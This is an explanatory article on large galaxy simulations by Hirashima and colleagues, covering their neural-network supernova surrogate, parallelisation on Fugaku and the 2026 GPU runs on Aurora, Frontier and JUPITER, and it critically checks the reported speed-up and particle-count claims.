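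It would be more useful to save some of the cubes that the main nodes send out during a long run and simulate those explosions directly. Doing this for 100 cubes would take about 500 node-hours on Fugaku. The cubes would contain the Milky Way's range of densities, older bubbles and neighbouring explosions, and the direct simulations could include the right heavy elements. This would measure the network's error per explosion under the conditions in the galaxy run, but not how those errors affect the galaxy over time.

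Simulating a galaxy of intermediate size would help test the network's long-term effect. Hirashima and colleagues list a 2024 conventional simulation by Steinwandel and colleagues, which modeled a galaxy of $2 \times 10^{11}$ solar masses with gas particles of four solar masses. Repeating it with the network would extend the test to a galaxy with ten times the mass of the dwarf galaxy.

In a passage quoted by Gough, the 2026 paper describes its supernova feedback as modelled "self-consistently within a galactic-scale simulation". This is true in that each star explodes at its own place and time, in gas produced by the simulation. But the accuracy of the gas's predicted response still depends on whether the gas resembles the clouds used to train the network.

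### Other ways to replace the calculation

The main alternative to the network is the momentum recipe. It cannot predict the lopsided shell, but it needs no training, takes almost no computing time, and can include the effect of heavy elements through a formula. Simulating the dwarf galaxy a third time, with a momentum recipe and the same 2,000-year step where possible, would show how much the network's extra detail changes the galaxy.

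Other kinds of neural network could also model supernovae. Hirashima and colleagues cite 2024 work by Auddy and colleagues, who used a physics-informed network to model gas moving under its own gravity. Building the equations into the network should make its predictions more reliable in unfamiliar conditions, although it would not remove the need for small time steps.

Hirashima's slides also include a graph neural network from a 2020 work by Alvaro Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues. It treats particles as points connected to their neighbours and learns how they push on one another. Applied to supernovae, it would avoid the blurring from the grid and the noise from redrawing particles. But it advances in many short steps, so errors can build up, as they could in 3D-MIM.

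The training simulations are public, so other groups can compare such methods on the same explosions. A fair comparison would include momentum as well as heat, and some clouds denser or richer in heavy elements than any the networks were trained on.

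## Splitting the galaxy across processors: 300 billion particles on Fugaku

With a fixed time step, all the particles advance together, so the many processors of a very large computer can share the work of each step. In the largest run of 2025, Hirashima's group divided one galaxy among 148,896 nodes of RIKEN's supercomputer Fugaku. Each node has a 48-core processor and 32 gigabytes of memory, which limited it to about two million of the 300 billion particles. A node can only compute with data in its own memory, so the nodes must exchange data over a network at every step.

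The group built this part of its code on FDPS, the Framework for Developing Particle Simulators, a library that began at RIKEN. Iwasawa, Tanikawa and colleagues (2016), in *Implementation and Performance of FDPS*, break one step of a parallel particle simulation into five parts:

1. Divide space into domains, one for each process. (A process is a running copy of the program. On Fugaku there was one per node.)
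2. Send each particle to the process whose domain it is in.
3. Send each process the information about other domains that it needs for computing forces.
4. Compute the forces.
5. Update the particles.

FDPS handles the first three and organises the fourth. The user defines a particle, the formula for the force between two particles and the rule for updating them. Iwasawa and colleagues give a complete 117-line gravity program that runs unchanged on a single core or a whole supercomputer. For the galaxy simulation, Hirashima's group modified FDPS to work with more than 10,000 processes.

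### Dividing space into domains

FDPS cuts the galaxy into slabs along one axis, each slab into columns, and each column into boxes. Slides by Hirashima give the grid for Fugaku as 47 × 48 × 66, which makes 148,896 domains. The cuts are unevenly spaced so that every domain needs about the same amount of work.

Sorting all 300 billion particles to place the cuts would take too long, so each process contributes a random sample of its particles. Processes that spend more time per particle contribute larger samples. The cuts put equal numbers of sampled particles into each domain, so regions that are slow to calculate get smaller domains.

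In a test with a Milky Way model, FDPS sampled an average of 500 particles per process. At that rate, Fugaku's processes would produce 74 million samples, far more than the two million particles one node holds. FDPS therefore splits the sorting across the slabs, with one process per slab sorting about 1.6 million samples.

This way of dividing space suits a galaxy poorly because it produces many long, narrow domains, which have a large surface for their volume. Particles are so crowded near the centre that the slabs passing through it have to be thin, and each slab has the same thickness all the way out to the edge of the halo. A domain measuring 100 × 100 × 100 parsecs has a surface of 60,000 square parsecs. One measuring 10 × 100 × 1,000 parsecs has the same volume but a surface of 222,000 square parsecs, so with random motions nearly four times as many particles would cross its faces and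 have to move to another node.

Bédorf, Gaburov and colleagues (2014) divided space differently in *24.77 Pflops on a Gravitational Tree-Code to Simulate the Milky Way Galaxy*. They ordered their particles along a Peano–Hilbert curve, a line that winds through all of space and keeps neighbouring points mostly close together. Cutting the curve into equal pieces gives fairly compact domains, but their jagged boundaries make it harder to work out what data each process needs from the others.

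Iwasawa, Namekata and colleagues (2019) had the same trouble with long domains when they simulated a planetary ring in *Implementation and Performance of Barnes-Hut N-body algorithm*. They divided the ring by angle and radius instead, and rotated the domains with it so that few particles crossed between them. Their method relies on the ring being narrow. In a galaxy, stars at different distances from the centre take very different times to orbit, so no single rotation speed would keep most of them in their domains.

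### From $N^2$ to $N \log N$

A tree code treats a distant cell of particles as one mass. The usual rule for when a cell is distant enough is

$$\frac{\ell}{d} < \theta$$

where $\ell$ is the width of the cell, $d$ its distance and $\theta$ a number that the user chooses, called the opening angle. The Milky Way test of FDPS used 0.4, so a cell 1,000 parsecs wide counted as one mass from 2,500 parsecs away. A smaller opening angle makes the forces more accurate but takes longer, and at zero the code would have to add up every pair.

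The rule also explains the logarithm. Cells twice as far away can be twice as wide, so each doubling of distance adds roughly the same number of cells to the sum. The number of doublings between the nearest particles and the edge of the galaxy grows only as $\log N$.

Bédorf and colleagues estimate that one force calculation for 100 billion stars takes about $10^{23}$ operations if the code adds up every pair, and about $10^{16}$ if it uses a tree. On Fugaku, the gravity calculation took $1.47 \times 10^{17}$ operations per step. Hirashima and colleagues count 27 operations per gravitational interaction, so each particle needed about 18,000 interactions per step instead of 300 billion.

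Many of those 18,000 are included because it makes the calculation faster on the hardware. The code goes through the tree once for each group of neighbouring particles, rather than once per particle, and makes a single interaction list of all the particles and cells that pull on the group. Going through the tree is slow because it means jumping around in memory, while working through a list is regular arithmetic, which processors do fast. Larger groups need fewer passes through the tree but have longer lists, because a cell must be far enough from every member of the group to be treated as a whole.

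The best group size on Fugaku was 2,048 particles. A list of about 18,000 entries is then roughly nine times as long as the group, close to the typical factor of ten given in *Accelerated FDPS* (Iwasawa, Namekata and colleagues, 2019).

### Exchanging tree summaries

Gravity reaches across the whole galaxy, so each process needs information from all the others, but a node can hold only a tiny fraction of the particles in memory. Each process therefore builds a tree from its own particles and sends every other process only the parts it needs, called a local essential tree. A neighbouring domain gets individual particles near the shared boundary, while a distant one may get just a total mass and its centre of gravity. Once a process has received these trees from all the others, it combines them with its own particles and computes the forces without further communication.

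If every process sent its summaries directly to every other process, each would send 148,895 messages, or 22 billion in all. Most would be tiny, but even a tiny message takes a minimum time to send. Hirashima and colleagues avoid this by sending the data in three stages. They arrange the processes in a three-dimensional grid that matches both the domains and Fugaku's network, and each stage moves data along only one axis.

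For example, data from process (5, 10, 20) to process (40, 30, 60) could travel like this:

- Along the first axis, to process (40, 10, 20).
- Along the second axis, to process (40, 30, 20).
- Along the third axis, to process (40, 30, 60).

At each stop, the process bundles all the data that has to go to the same next stop. It exchanges data with 46 others in its row along the first axis, 47 along the second and 65 along the third, so it sends 158 messages instead of 148,895. With $p$ processes, the number of messages each one sends grows as $p^{1/3}$ instead of $p$, but most data crosses the network three times. This trade-off is worthwhile when messages are small and numerous, but it doesn't help a process that has a lot of data to send, such as one with a long, thin domain.

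### Relative positions in single precision

Fugaku's processors do twice as many operations per second in single precision (about seven significant digits) as in double precision (about sixteen). Seven digits are plenty for calculating the force between two particles but too few for storing their positions in a galaxy.

Single precision can store the position of a particle 8,000 parsecs from the centre, about as far out as the Sun, only to the nearest 0.0005 parsecs. A cloud drifting at 1 km/s moves about 0.002 parsecs in a 2,000-year step, so rounding could change that movement by up to 12 percent. The calculated separation between two nearby particles would also have a noticeable error, because subtracting their positions cancels the digits they share but not the rounding errors.

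The code therefore stores positions and velocities in double precision. Before computing the forces on a group of particles, it subtracts the position of a reference point in the group from all the positions involved, then converts the differences to single precision. If the group is ten parsecs across, the rounding error within it is less than a millionth of a parsec. Distant masses have larger relative coordinates and so larger rounding errors, but an error of one part in ten million in their distance hardly affects their pull.

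### Generating fast code for each processor

The routine that computes the interactions is short, but it runs quadrillions of times per step, and making it fast requires different code for each type of processor. The team generates this code with PIKG, the Particle-particle Interaction Kernel Generator. ("Kernel" here means a program's innermost routine, not the SPH kernel.) The programmer writes the formula in a simple language, and PIKG turns it into code for a particular processor, about 500 lines for Fugaku.

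Hirashima and colleagues tested these routines on Fugaku and on two smaller machines, the Flatiron Institute's Rusty cluster in New York and the GPU machine Miyabi. The table gives the routines' speed on a single core or GPU as a percentage of the theoretical maximum. The Rusty figures are for runs with AVX-512, the widest vector instructions its AMD processors support.

| Calculation | Operations per pair | Fugaku core | Rusty core | Miyabi GPU |
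|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 27 | 29% | 69% | 38% |
| Gas density and pressure | 73 | 17% | 67% | Under 1% |
| Gas forces | 101 | 15% | 62% | 2.8% |

Fugaku's processor takes nine clock cycles to finish a multiplication and addition. Working on many pairs of particles at once can hide this delay, but the processor has too few registers (the small stores that hold numbers during a calculation) to work on enough pairs. PIKG gets around this by splitting the loop into smaller pieces, although saving and reloading the intermediate results takes extra time.

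For gas, the code also has to evaluate the SPH kernel function $W$ for every pair. PIKG divides the function into sections and replaces each with a short polynomial, whose coefficients the processor can keep in its registers. This works well on Fugaku and with AVX-512, but with Rusty's older AVX2 instructions the processor has to fetch the coefficients from memory, and the efficiency for gas density drops from 67 to 12 percent. The very low efficiency for gas on the GPU was a bigger problem for the group's later move to GPU machines.

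### Where the 20 seconds went

One step of the largest run took 20.3 seconds:

| Part of the step | Time (seconds) | Share of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging tree summaries | 3.9 | 19% |
| Dividing space and exchanging particles | 3.9 | 19% |
| Computing gravity | 1.6 | 8% |
| Everything else, including trees, gas forces and SPH kernel sizes | About 11 | 54% |

The shares are approximate, because the time for each part is that of the slowest process.

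Over the whole step, the code averaged 8.2 petaflops ($8.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second), only 0.9 percent of the processors' theoretical maximum. In the gravity calculation it reached 90.2 petaflops, or 9.9 percent. Gravity accounts for 88 percent of the arithmetic but only 8 percent of the time, so a faster gravity routine could shorten the step by at most 8 percent.

The 9.9 percent is also well below the 29 percent that a single core achieves on the same routine. This is partly because the domains balance the total work, including the gas, so some processes have more gravity to compute than others, and the measurement uses the slowest one.

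The low overall figure matters less than the time per step, because petaflops are a poor measure of a galaxy code. Larger groups would add arithmetic to every step and raise the figure without making the simulated galaxy more accurate. Hirashima and colleagues were aiming for about 10 seconds per step. In this test the code divided space and exchanged particles at every step, but they point out that it doesn't need to. Skipping this in most steps would cut the time to about 16.5 seconds.

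Other codes have spent far less of their time on communication. The planetary ring simulation used 160,000 processes and 1.6 trillion particles, and communication took 0.09 of the about 2.9 seconds in a step. It had five times as many particles per process, and a domain's surface grows more slowly than its volume, so fuller domains have less to exchange for each particle. The ring code also combined neighbouring domains into groups and sent one summary per group to distant processes. It kept the same interaction lists for several steps, which let it skip most of the other work. A galaxy code could use the same grouping, but reusing lists is harder after a supernova prediction has moved a quarter of a million particles at once.

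Including gas makes a Milky Way simulation about 150 times slower than one with only stars and dark matter, even with the surrogate model and a much bigger computer. Bédorf and colleagues timed a gas-free model with 242 billion particles on 18,600 GPUs of the American supercomputer Titan. Each step took about five seconds and covered 75,000 years, so a billion years would take less than a day. On Fugaku, a galaxy of similar size with gas needs 37 times as many steps, and each step takes four times as long.

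### How well the code scales

In the weak-scaling test, the group kept two million particles on each node and increased the number of nodes from 128 to 148,896. Because of the tree, the time per step would ideally grow only as $\log N$, where $N$ is the total number of particles. By that standard, the efficiency on 148,896 nodes was 54 percent of that on 128. Without the allowance for $\log N$, it would be about 40 percent, so a step took roughly two and a half times as long as on 128 nodes.

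That is a good result for a machine 1,160 times as large, especially since the test was harder than usual. Weak-scaling tests often enlarge the simulated volume, but here the galaxy stayed the same size and the particles became lighter, so the domains shrank.

Strong scaling, with a fixed number of particles, is harder to judge because no single galaxy could both fit in the memory of 128 nodes and give 148,896 nodes enough work. The group therefore used three models, each for part of the range. The largest covers only 67,680 to 148,896 nodes, little more than a doubling. The force calculations sped up almost in proportion to the number of nodes, but exchanging particles and tree summaries increasingly limited the overall speedup. In the slides *N-body/smoothed-particle hydrodynamics simulations of disk galaxies accelerated with AI*, Fujii, Hirashima and colleagues describe communication as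 a crucial problem above 10,000 nodes.

In the test on Rusty, 193 nodes with 1.5 terabytes of memory each could hold 230 billion particles, nearly as many as in the Fugaku run. With only about 9,300 processes, each holding 25 million particles, the gravity calculation reached 35.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. But computing the forces took at least 156 seconds per step, so simulating a billion years would take about two and a half years. A small cluster with enough memory can hold a star-by-star model of the Milky Way, but Fugaku can run it in a reasonable time.

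On Miyabi, the group simulated 20 billion particles with 1,024 GPUs and reached 5.6 petaflops for gravity, 8.1 percent of the maximum. The best group size there was 65,536 particles, 32 times that on Fugaku, because a GPU needs a lot of work at once to run efficiently. Moving data to the GPU also takes time. If the processor sends each interaction list in full, it sends the same particles about ten times. *Accelerated FDPS* describes how to avoid this by sending each particle once and then sending lists that contain only index numbers.

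### What the 113-fold speed-up assumes

RIKEN announced that the new method was more than 100 times faster than earlier ones. Each step covers 2,000 years and takes 20 seconds, so simulating a million years takes 500 steps and 10,000 seconds, or 2.78 hours. Hirashima and colleagues compare this with their estimate of 315 hours for a conventional code. They multiplied the 0.0125 hours needed for a run with 150 million particles by $2{,}000^{4/3}$ to get that estimate.

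Dividing 315 by 2.78 gives 113. For a billion years, the same figures give 36 years against 115 days.

Nobody has run a conventional code at this size, so the team estimated the 315 hours by scaling up a much smaller test. The test's figure of 0.0125 hours per million years comes from GIZMO measurements by Hopkins and colleagues. Hirashima and colleagues read these as 50,000 core-hours for two billion years, or 25 hours on 2,000 cores. However, according to the caption to those measurements, the test ran to 25 percent of the age of the universe, or about 3.4 billion years. If so, the estimate falls to about 183 hours and the speed-up to 66.

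The number of cores matters far more. The estimate has 2,000 times as many particles and about 25,000 times as much work, but keeps the conventional code on the same 2,000 cores because its test galaxy ran no faster on more. Each core would handle 150 million particles, as many as the whole galaxy in the original test. A larger simulation can use more cores, and Hopkins reports close to ideal scaling on more than 16,000 cores for the same kind of galaxy with about a billion particles. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of cores if the rest of the estimate stays the same.

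| Cores for the conventional code | Hours per million years | Fugaku run compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000, as Hirashima and colleagues assume | 315 | 113 times faster |
| 16,384, the most that Hopkins and colleagues tested on one galaxy | 38 | 14 times faster |
| 4.2 million, or 14,000 per billion particles | 0.15 | 18 times slower |

The last row is unrealistic because the conventional code would have to complete each 200-year step in about a tenth of a second, and exchanging tree summaries alone took Fugaku almost four seconds. But it shows that the 113 comes mostly from the assumed number of cores. The middle row is the fairest of the three because it is based on a number of cores that the conventional code has been able to use.

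By the team's own figures, the new simulation uses roughly 30 times as many core-hours (the number of cores multiplied by the running time) as a conventional one would. For each million years simulated, the Fugaku run used 7.15 million cores for 2.78 hours, or about 20 million core-hours. The conventional estimate is 2,000 cores for 315 hours, or 630,000 core-hours. The factor is rough because the cores are of different types, but the new simulation clearly saves waiting time, not processor time. Getting a result in four months instead of 36 years is well worth the extra processor time for anyone who can get nearly all of Fugaku for that long.

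On the same computer, the surrogate model lets the group's own code take 2,000-year steps after a supernova instead of the 200-year steps it needed before. If every step takes equally long, this makes the simulation ten times faster.

This figure is also uncertain, but less so. It assumes that all particles share the short step. A code with individual time steps would run faster, but by less than a factor of two if communication takes as long as computing the forces, so the network would still make the simulation more than five times faster. However, the 200-year step comes from early in a run, when the galaxy is still smooth. If the step later shrinks to 100 years, the gain doubles to twentyfold.

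## Running 5.4 trillion particles on Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER

On Fugaku, one step of the 300-billion-particle simulation took about 20 seconds, with CPUs doing all the calculation. Frontier, Aurora and JUPITER get most of their speed from GPUs. The team's code had used GPUs mainly for gravity, but by November 2026 the team had a version that ran efficiently on all three machines. AstroArts reports that this version processed 144 billion particles a second on Aurora, almost ten times the rate on Fugaku.

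### Three machines with different GPUs

In June 2026 all three machines were among the five fastest supercomputers in the world. Their speeds on the standard benchmark, which solves a large system of linear equations, are similar, but their designs are not. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.)

| | Frontier | Aurora | JUPITER Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | About 9,400 | 10,624 | About 5,900 |
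| GPUs in each node | 4 AMD MI250X | 6 Intel Max 1550 | 4 NVIDIA GH200 |
| CPU cores in each node | 64 | 104 | 288 |
| Benchmark speed (operations a second) | $1.35 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.01 \times 10^{18}$ | $1.00 \times 10^{18}$ |
| GPU memory (petabytes) | 4.8 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| GPU and CPU memory together (petabytes) | 9.6 | 20 | 5.1 |

Each AMD and Intel GPU in the table consists of two halves, and programmers usually run a separate process on each half. A node then has eight processes on Frontier, twelve on Aurora and four on JUPITER. The full machines have about 75,000, 127,000 and 24,000 processes respectively, so the code has to divide the galaxy into a different number of domains on each machine.

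The GPUs also differ in ways that affect the innermost routines. Each runs its threads in groups that carry out the same instruction. NVIDIA's GPUs use groups of 32, AMD's MI250X uses groups of 64, and Intel's uses groups of 16 or 32. A routine that fills a group on one GPU can leave part of a group idle on another. Single precision doubles the arithmetic speed on JUPITER, as it did on Fugaku. On Aurora's GPUs, single and double precision have the same nominal speed, so the main benefit of single precision there is moving less data.

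JUPITER's hardware was the most familiar to the team. It uses the GH200, which slides from a RIKEN seminar also list as the GPU in Miyabi, a machine the team used in 2025. The 2025 tests included no AMD or Intel GPUs, which Frontier and Aurora use respectively.

### Moving the gas calculation to GPUs

A GPU has thousands of simple arithmetic units and runs fastest when it does a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory. The gravity calculation is close to ideal for this, since it took about 490,000 operations per particle in each step on Fugaku. One pass of the gas-force routine takes only about 10,000 operations for a gas particle with 100 neighbours. The GPU also has to fetch more data for that particle, including its velocity, density, pressure and kernel size.

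Finding each gas particle's neighbours efficiently on a GPU is also difficult. The gravity calculation ran best on Miyabi with groups of 65,536 particles sharing one interaction list. If the gas routine used groups that large, it would compare each particle with at least 65,536 candidates to find about 100 neighbours. The gas routine therefore needs smaller groups or another search method, and both give the GPU less regular work.

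This helps to explain the 2025 measurements on Miyabi, where the gravity routines reached 38 percent of the theoretical maximum and the gas routines less than 3 percent. Leaving the gas on the CPUs would also have been too slow, because gravity took only 8 percent of each step on Fugaku. Making a step ten times faster requires speeding up parts that account for at least 90 percent of its running time, so faster gravity alone can't explain the rate on Aurora. The gas forces, the tree building and the communication must also take much less time per particle than they did on Fugaku.

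The usual way to do this is to keep the particles in GPU memory for the whole step. *SFUMATO#* (2026), which describes a GPU code for star formation, explains why this takes so much rewriting. Most astrophysics codes were first written for CPUs, and CPU and GPU memory are generally separate, so the program needs an explicit instruction for every transfer between them. Nodes exchange messages through a standard library called MPI, which does not automatically wait for the GPU. Unless the programmer adds that wait, a node may send positions that its GPU hasn't finished updating. The receiving node would then compute forces from a mixture of old and new positions, and the program might not report an error.

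The team also had to choose a programming system. According to *SFUMATO#*, the main options cover these GPUs:

| System | NVIDIA | AMD | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Yes | No | No |
| HIP | Yes | Yes | No |
| SYCL | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A single version written in SYCL could run on all three machines, but code written in each GPU manufacturer's own system is often faster. Separate versions take more work to maintain, and a correction made in one can be left out of another. Hirashima's slides from February 2026 mention both CUDA and SYCL, which suggests a mixture. PIKG, the team's code generator, makes such a mixture easier to manage.

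Hirashima says that good performance on all three systems required specific optimisations (statement given in Dutch in Nouwen, 2026, *Simulatie van de Melkweg bereikt recordresolutie met behulp van drie supercomputers*). The code is "architecture-agnostic" in the sense that the physics and overall structure are the same on all three machines. The innermost routines and settings such as group size depend on the GPU, so the same compiled program doesn't run everywhere.

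### What 144 billion particles a second means

If Aurora kept up this rate with 5.4 trillion particles, one step took

$$\frac{5.4 \times 10^{12}}{1.44 \times 10^{11}\ \text{per second}} \approx 37\ \text{seconds}$$

This assumes that the rate covers a complete step, including communication, and that the team measured it in the largest run. If they measured it with fewer particles, the largest run may have been somewhat faster or slower.

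For comparison, Frontier-E, a cosmological simulation on Frontier, processed 46.6 billion particles a second, according to *Cosmological Hydrodynamics at Exascale*. The table also includes the 2014 Milky Way simulation by Bédorf and colleagues, which left out gas.

| Simulation | Computer | Gas | Particles | Seconds per step | Particles per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bédorf and colleagues, 2014 | Titan | No | 242 billion | 5 | 48 billion |
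| Hirashima and colleagues, 2025 | Fugaku | Yes | 300 billion | 20 | 15 billion |
| Frontier-E | Frontier | Yes | 4 trillion | 86 | 46.6 billion |
| Hirashima and colleagues, 2026 | Aurora | Yes | 5.4 trillion | 37 | 144 billion |

The times for Frontier-E and the 2026 run are the number of particles divided by the rate. The table isn't a fair comparison of the codes, because they do different amounts of work per particle. Frontier-E, for example, has to account for the expansion of the universe.

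If the Aurora run used the whole machine, each of its 64,000 GPUs processed about 2.3 million particles a second. Titan's GPUs each processed about 2.6 million without gas, although their theoretical speed was less than a tenth as high. The extra computation needed to simulate gas has therefore offset a decade of gains in hardware speed.

Aurora has one fourteenth as many nodes as Fugaku, and each handles about 140 times as many particles a second. Part of this improvement comes from having more particles in each domain. Spreading 5.4 trillion particles over the whole of Aurora would put about 85 million on each GPU, compared with two million on each Fugaku node. The share of particles near a domain's surface is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number inside, so it would be about 3.5 times smaller on Aurora, and the processes would exchange less data per particle.

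AstroArts reports "high efficiency" on all three machines, which can mean either a high share of the theoretical maximum speed or good scaling. These two measures can differ widely. On Fugaku, the 2025 code had a weak-scaling efficiency of 54 percent but reached only 0.9 percent of the theoretical maximum speed.

If gravity still takes 490,000 operations per particle, Aurora's 144 billion particles a second amounts to roughly 70 petaflops averaged over the whole step, or 3 to 4 percent of the machine's theoretical maximum of about two exaflops. The real figure is probably higher, because GPUs run best with large groups, which have longer interaction lists. But more operations a second don't necessarily mean a faster simulation. Frontier-E reached a peak of 513 petaflops while processing only a third as many particles a second as the galaxy code did on Aurora.

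### Separate runs on each machine

Several news reports say that the team combined the three supercomputers. This idea seems to come from the University of Tokyo's announcement, because Nouwen, whose article is based on it, writes of combining the computing power of several machines. Nouwen also describes software that the team adapted to run on three different systems. Gough writes that the machines were linked and that each ran the same software. Adrien (2026) writes in *L'IA permet de simuler la Voie lactée étoile par étoile* that the team tested its software on three supercomputers, and does not mention a link between them.

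To show that one code is efficient on GPUs from three manufacturers, the team also had to measure it on each machine separately, because a combined run would only have shown the speed of the slowest part.

The 5.4-trillion-particle run was therefore on a single machine, most likely Aurora, judging by memory. In the 2025 tests, the Rusty cluster held 230 billion particles in 193 nodes with 1.5 terabytes each, or at most about 1,260 bytes per particle. At that rate, 5.4 trillion particles would need 6.8 petabytes. Aurora has enough memory in its GPUs alone, while Frontier has enough only if the code uses both CPU and GPU memory. JUPITER has only 5.1 petabytes in total, but it can't be ruled out because the 2026 code may store less data for each particle. AstroArts also gives Aurora's speed but not that of the other two machines, which makes Aurora more likely.

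According to the paper, the largest run used 5.4 trillion particles, 18 times the number in 2025, and Gough quotes the same figure. AstroArts gives up to five trillion, or about 17 times. The difference is probably due to rounding.

### Is it 10,000 times larger than earlier simulations?

The paper says its largest simulation has about 10,000 times as many particles as "state-of-the-art simulations". This is about right for simulations of single galaxies with gas, excluding the team's own earlier work. Hirashima and colleagues list a simulation of a Milky Way-sized galaxy with 200 million particles and one of a smaller galaxy with 640 million. The new run has 27,000 and 8,400 times as many, respectively. It has 5,400 times as many as the one billion that AstroArts gives as a round figure for the limit of conventional codes.

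The ratio is much smaller for other kinds of simulation:

| Simulation | What it covers | Gas | Particles | How many times larger the 2026 run is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, FIRE-2 test (2017) | Milky Way-sized galaxy | Yes | 150 million | 36,000 |
| Conventional, in the team's list | Milky Way-sized galaxy | Yes | 200 million | 27,000 |
| Conventional, in the team's list | Smaller galaxy | Yes | 640 million | 8,400 |
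| Bédorf and colleagues (2014), main run | Milky Way | No | 51 billion | 106 |
| Bédorf and colleagues (2014), scaling test | Milky Way | No | 242 billion | 22 |
| Hirashima and colleagues (2025) | Milky Way | Yes | 300 billion | 18 |
| Ishiyama and colleagues (2012) | Part of the universe | No | About 1 trillion | 5 |
| Frontier-E | Part of the universe | Yes | 4 trillion | 1.35 |
| Aurora cosmology runs (2026) | Part of the universe | No | 13.4 trillion each | 0.4 |

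Most of the 10,000-fold increase came in 2025, when the team went from the conventional limit to 300 billion particles. The further 18-fold increase from 2025 to 2026 required the new GPU code.

The 2026 run also has more particles than any earlier simulation in the table that includes gas. *OpenCosmo* (2026), which presents a public archive of cosmological data, calls Frontier-E the largest hydrodynamic simulation so far, with just over four trillion particles. But Frontier-E covers a cube 4.66 billion parsecs wide, so each particle represents about a billion solar masses on average. A galaxy like the Milky Way would consist of only about a thousand particles.

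The same is true of the Aurora cosmology runs, which have the most particles in this table. Each covers a region 28.6 billion light-years wide, as 刘霞 reported, so one dark matter particle represents about two billion solar masses. Particles that heavy allow time steps of millions of years, which is partly why the two simulations could finish in about four days.

The number of particles is also a poor guide to how long a simulation runs. The Milky Way-like galaxy in *The inner galaxy as a window on its early assembly* (2026), from the Auriga Superstars simulations, has star particles of about 800 solar masses and dark matter particles of about 50,000 solar masses. A galaxy with the mass of the team's model would need only about 90 million such particles, 60,000 times fewer than the team's 5.4 trillion. But the Auriga simulation forms its galaxy within an expanding universe, including the gas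 and small galaxies that fall into it over billions of years, whereas the team's model starts with a finished disk.

Adding particles doesn't always add the same kind of detail. Auriga Superstars turns one gas cell into many light star particles instead of one heavy one, so the stars trace the galaxy's shape more finely, but the gas is no better resolved. In the 2026 run, the mass of the gas particles matters most for supernovae.

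### How particles correspond to stars

Gough says that simulating individual stars means using particles of one solar mass. The model galaxy has a mass of about 1.2 trillion Suns, so 1.2 trillion particles would be enough for every particle, including dark matter, to have that mass. With 5.4 trillion, the average particle mass is about 0.22 solar masses.

How this mass is divided depends on how many particles represent each component. If the team kept the proportions and total masses of 2025, the figures would be:

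| Component | Particles in 2025 | Mass of each (solar masses) | Particles in 2026 | Mass of each (solar masses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | 180 billion | 6.0 | 3.2 trillion | 0.33 |
| Stars | 72 billion | 0.75 | 1.3 trillion | 0.04 |
| Gas | 49 billion | 0.75 | 0.9 trillion | 0.04 |

The team could instead have kept star and gas particles at about one solar mass and used nearly all the additional particles for dark matter. Each dark matter particle would then be about 0.2 solar masses. This seems unlikely, because dark matter needs the least detail and simulators normally give it the heaviest particles.

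A star particle of 0.04 solar masses is lighter than any real star, since an object needs about 0.08 solar masses to sustain hydrogen fusion. A star like the Sun would correspond to 24 particles. The starting disk would have 1.3 trillion star particles, or around ten for every star in the Milky Way, which has somewhat more than 100 billion stars. Each particle follows its own orbit instead of clumping with others into a star, and together the particles show how the mass of the stars is distributed.

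Making particles lighter than real stars has limited value for simulating the old stars in the disk. A model with too few particles is too grainy, and its heavy particles scatter one another in a way that real stars do not. Lighter particles reduce this effect, but once they are lighter than stars, the simulated disk becomes smoother than a real one, which consists of separate stars.

The lighter gas particles are more useful. SPH averages over about 100 neighbouring particles, so the smallest amount of gas it can resolve would fall from about 75 solar masses to about 4. That is fine enough to follow small, dense clumps in a star-forming cloud, but too coarse to show a single star like the Sun forming.

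The code therefore still creates stars by a rule. It picks a mass at random from the range found among real stars and takes that mass from the gas. A star of ten solar masses uses up about 13 gas particles of 0.75 solar masses each, or about 240 of 0.04 solar masses. In gas with 1,000 atoms per cubic centimetre, those 240 particles would come from within about half a parsec. The code then has to combine them into one particle for the star to move, age and explode as a single object.

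### Twenty times faster than a direct calculation

Nouwen reports that, according to the researchers, the AI model makes the simulation about 20 times faster than calculating the same process in the usual detailed way. The factor matches the ratio of two time steps. Hirashima gives about 100 years for the step that a direct calculation of a supernova needs, and the code with the network used 2,000 years in 2025:

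$$\frac{2{,}000\ \text{years}}{100\ \text{years}} = 20$$

If that is where the number comes from, it compares the same code on the same computer with and without the surrogate model, so it does not include the gain from faster GPUs or the 113-fold speed-up claimed in 2025. As with the tenfold estimate for Fugaku, the gain over a code with individual time steps would be smaller.

The dwarf galaxy simulation ran only four times faster with the network. Lighter gas particles could increase this speedup, because a direct calculation would then need timesteps well below 100 years, but only if the code with the network can keep its 2,000-year timestep.

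### What can run in 20 days

AstroArts says that calculations 100 times as large as before can now run in less than 20 days. It does not say which earlier calculations it means or how much galactic history the new ones would cover. The baseline can't be the 2025 run, since 100 times that would be 30 trillion particles, more than five times as many as in the largest run.

Other interpretations can be tested using Aurora's speed. At 144 billion particle updates a second, Aurora can perform about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ updates in 20 days, where each update advances one particle by one step. Dividing this total by the number of particles gives the number of steps. The table assumes that each step covers 2,000 years.

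| Number of particles | Where the number comes from | Seconds per step | Time simulated in 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 billion | 100 times the size implied by the "10,000 times" claim | 0.4 | 9.2 billion years |
| 100 billion | 100 times the conventional limit of one billion | 0.7 | 5 billion years |
| 340 billion | 100 times an earlier run by the team | 2.4 | 1.5 billion years |
| 5.4 trillion | The largest run of 2026 | 37 | 92 million years |

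The times in the upper rows are too short. A run with only 54 billion particles would give each of Aurora's GPUs fewer than a million, and communication would take up a much larger share of each step.

The third row is the best match. The collaboration has released a video from a Milky Way simulation with 3.4 billion particles, and 100 times that number is 340 billion. Simulating a billion years, the period the team has used in its other estimates, would take about 14 days at full speed, so "under 20 days" is reasonable if some speed is lost. This would also be an advance over 2025, when RIKEN estimated that simulating a billion years with 300 billion particles would take 115 days on Fugaku. At Aurora's rate, that 300-billion-particle simulation would take 12 days.

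Simulating a billion years with 5.4 trillion particles would take about 217 days on what is probably the whole of Aurora, so the 20-day figure does not apply to a run of this size. The run would need 500,000 steps of 2,000 years, each taking 37 seconds to compute.

Even the 217-day estimate assumes that the simulation keeps the 2,000-year step, which would break the Courant condition if the gas particles are 0.04 solar masses each. At the density limit for using the network, the condition would then allow steps of at most 400 years. The simulation would need 2.5 million such steps and take about three years.

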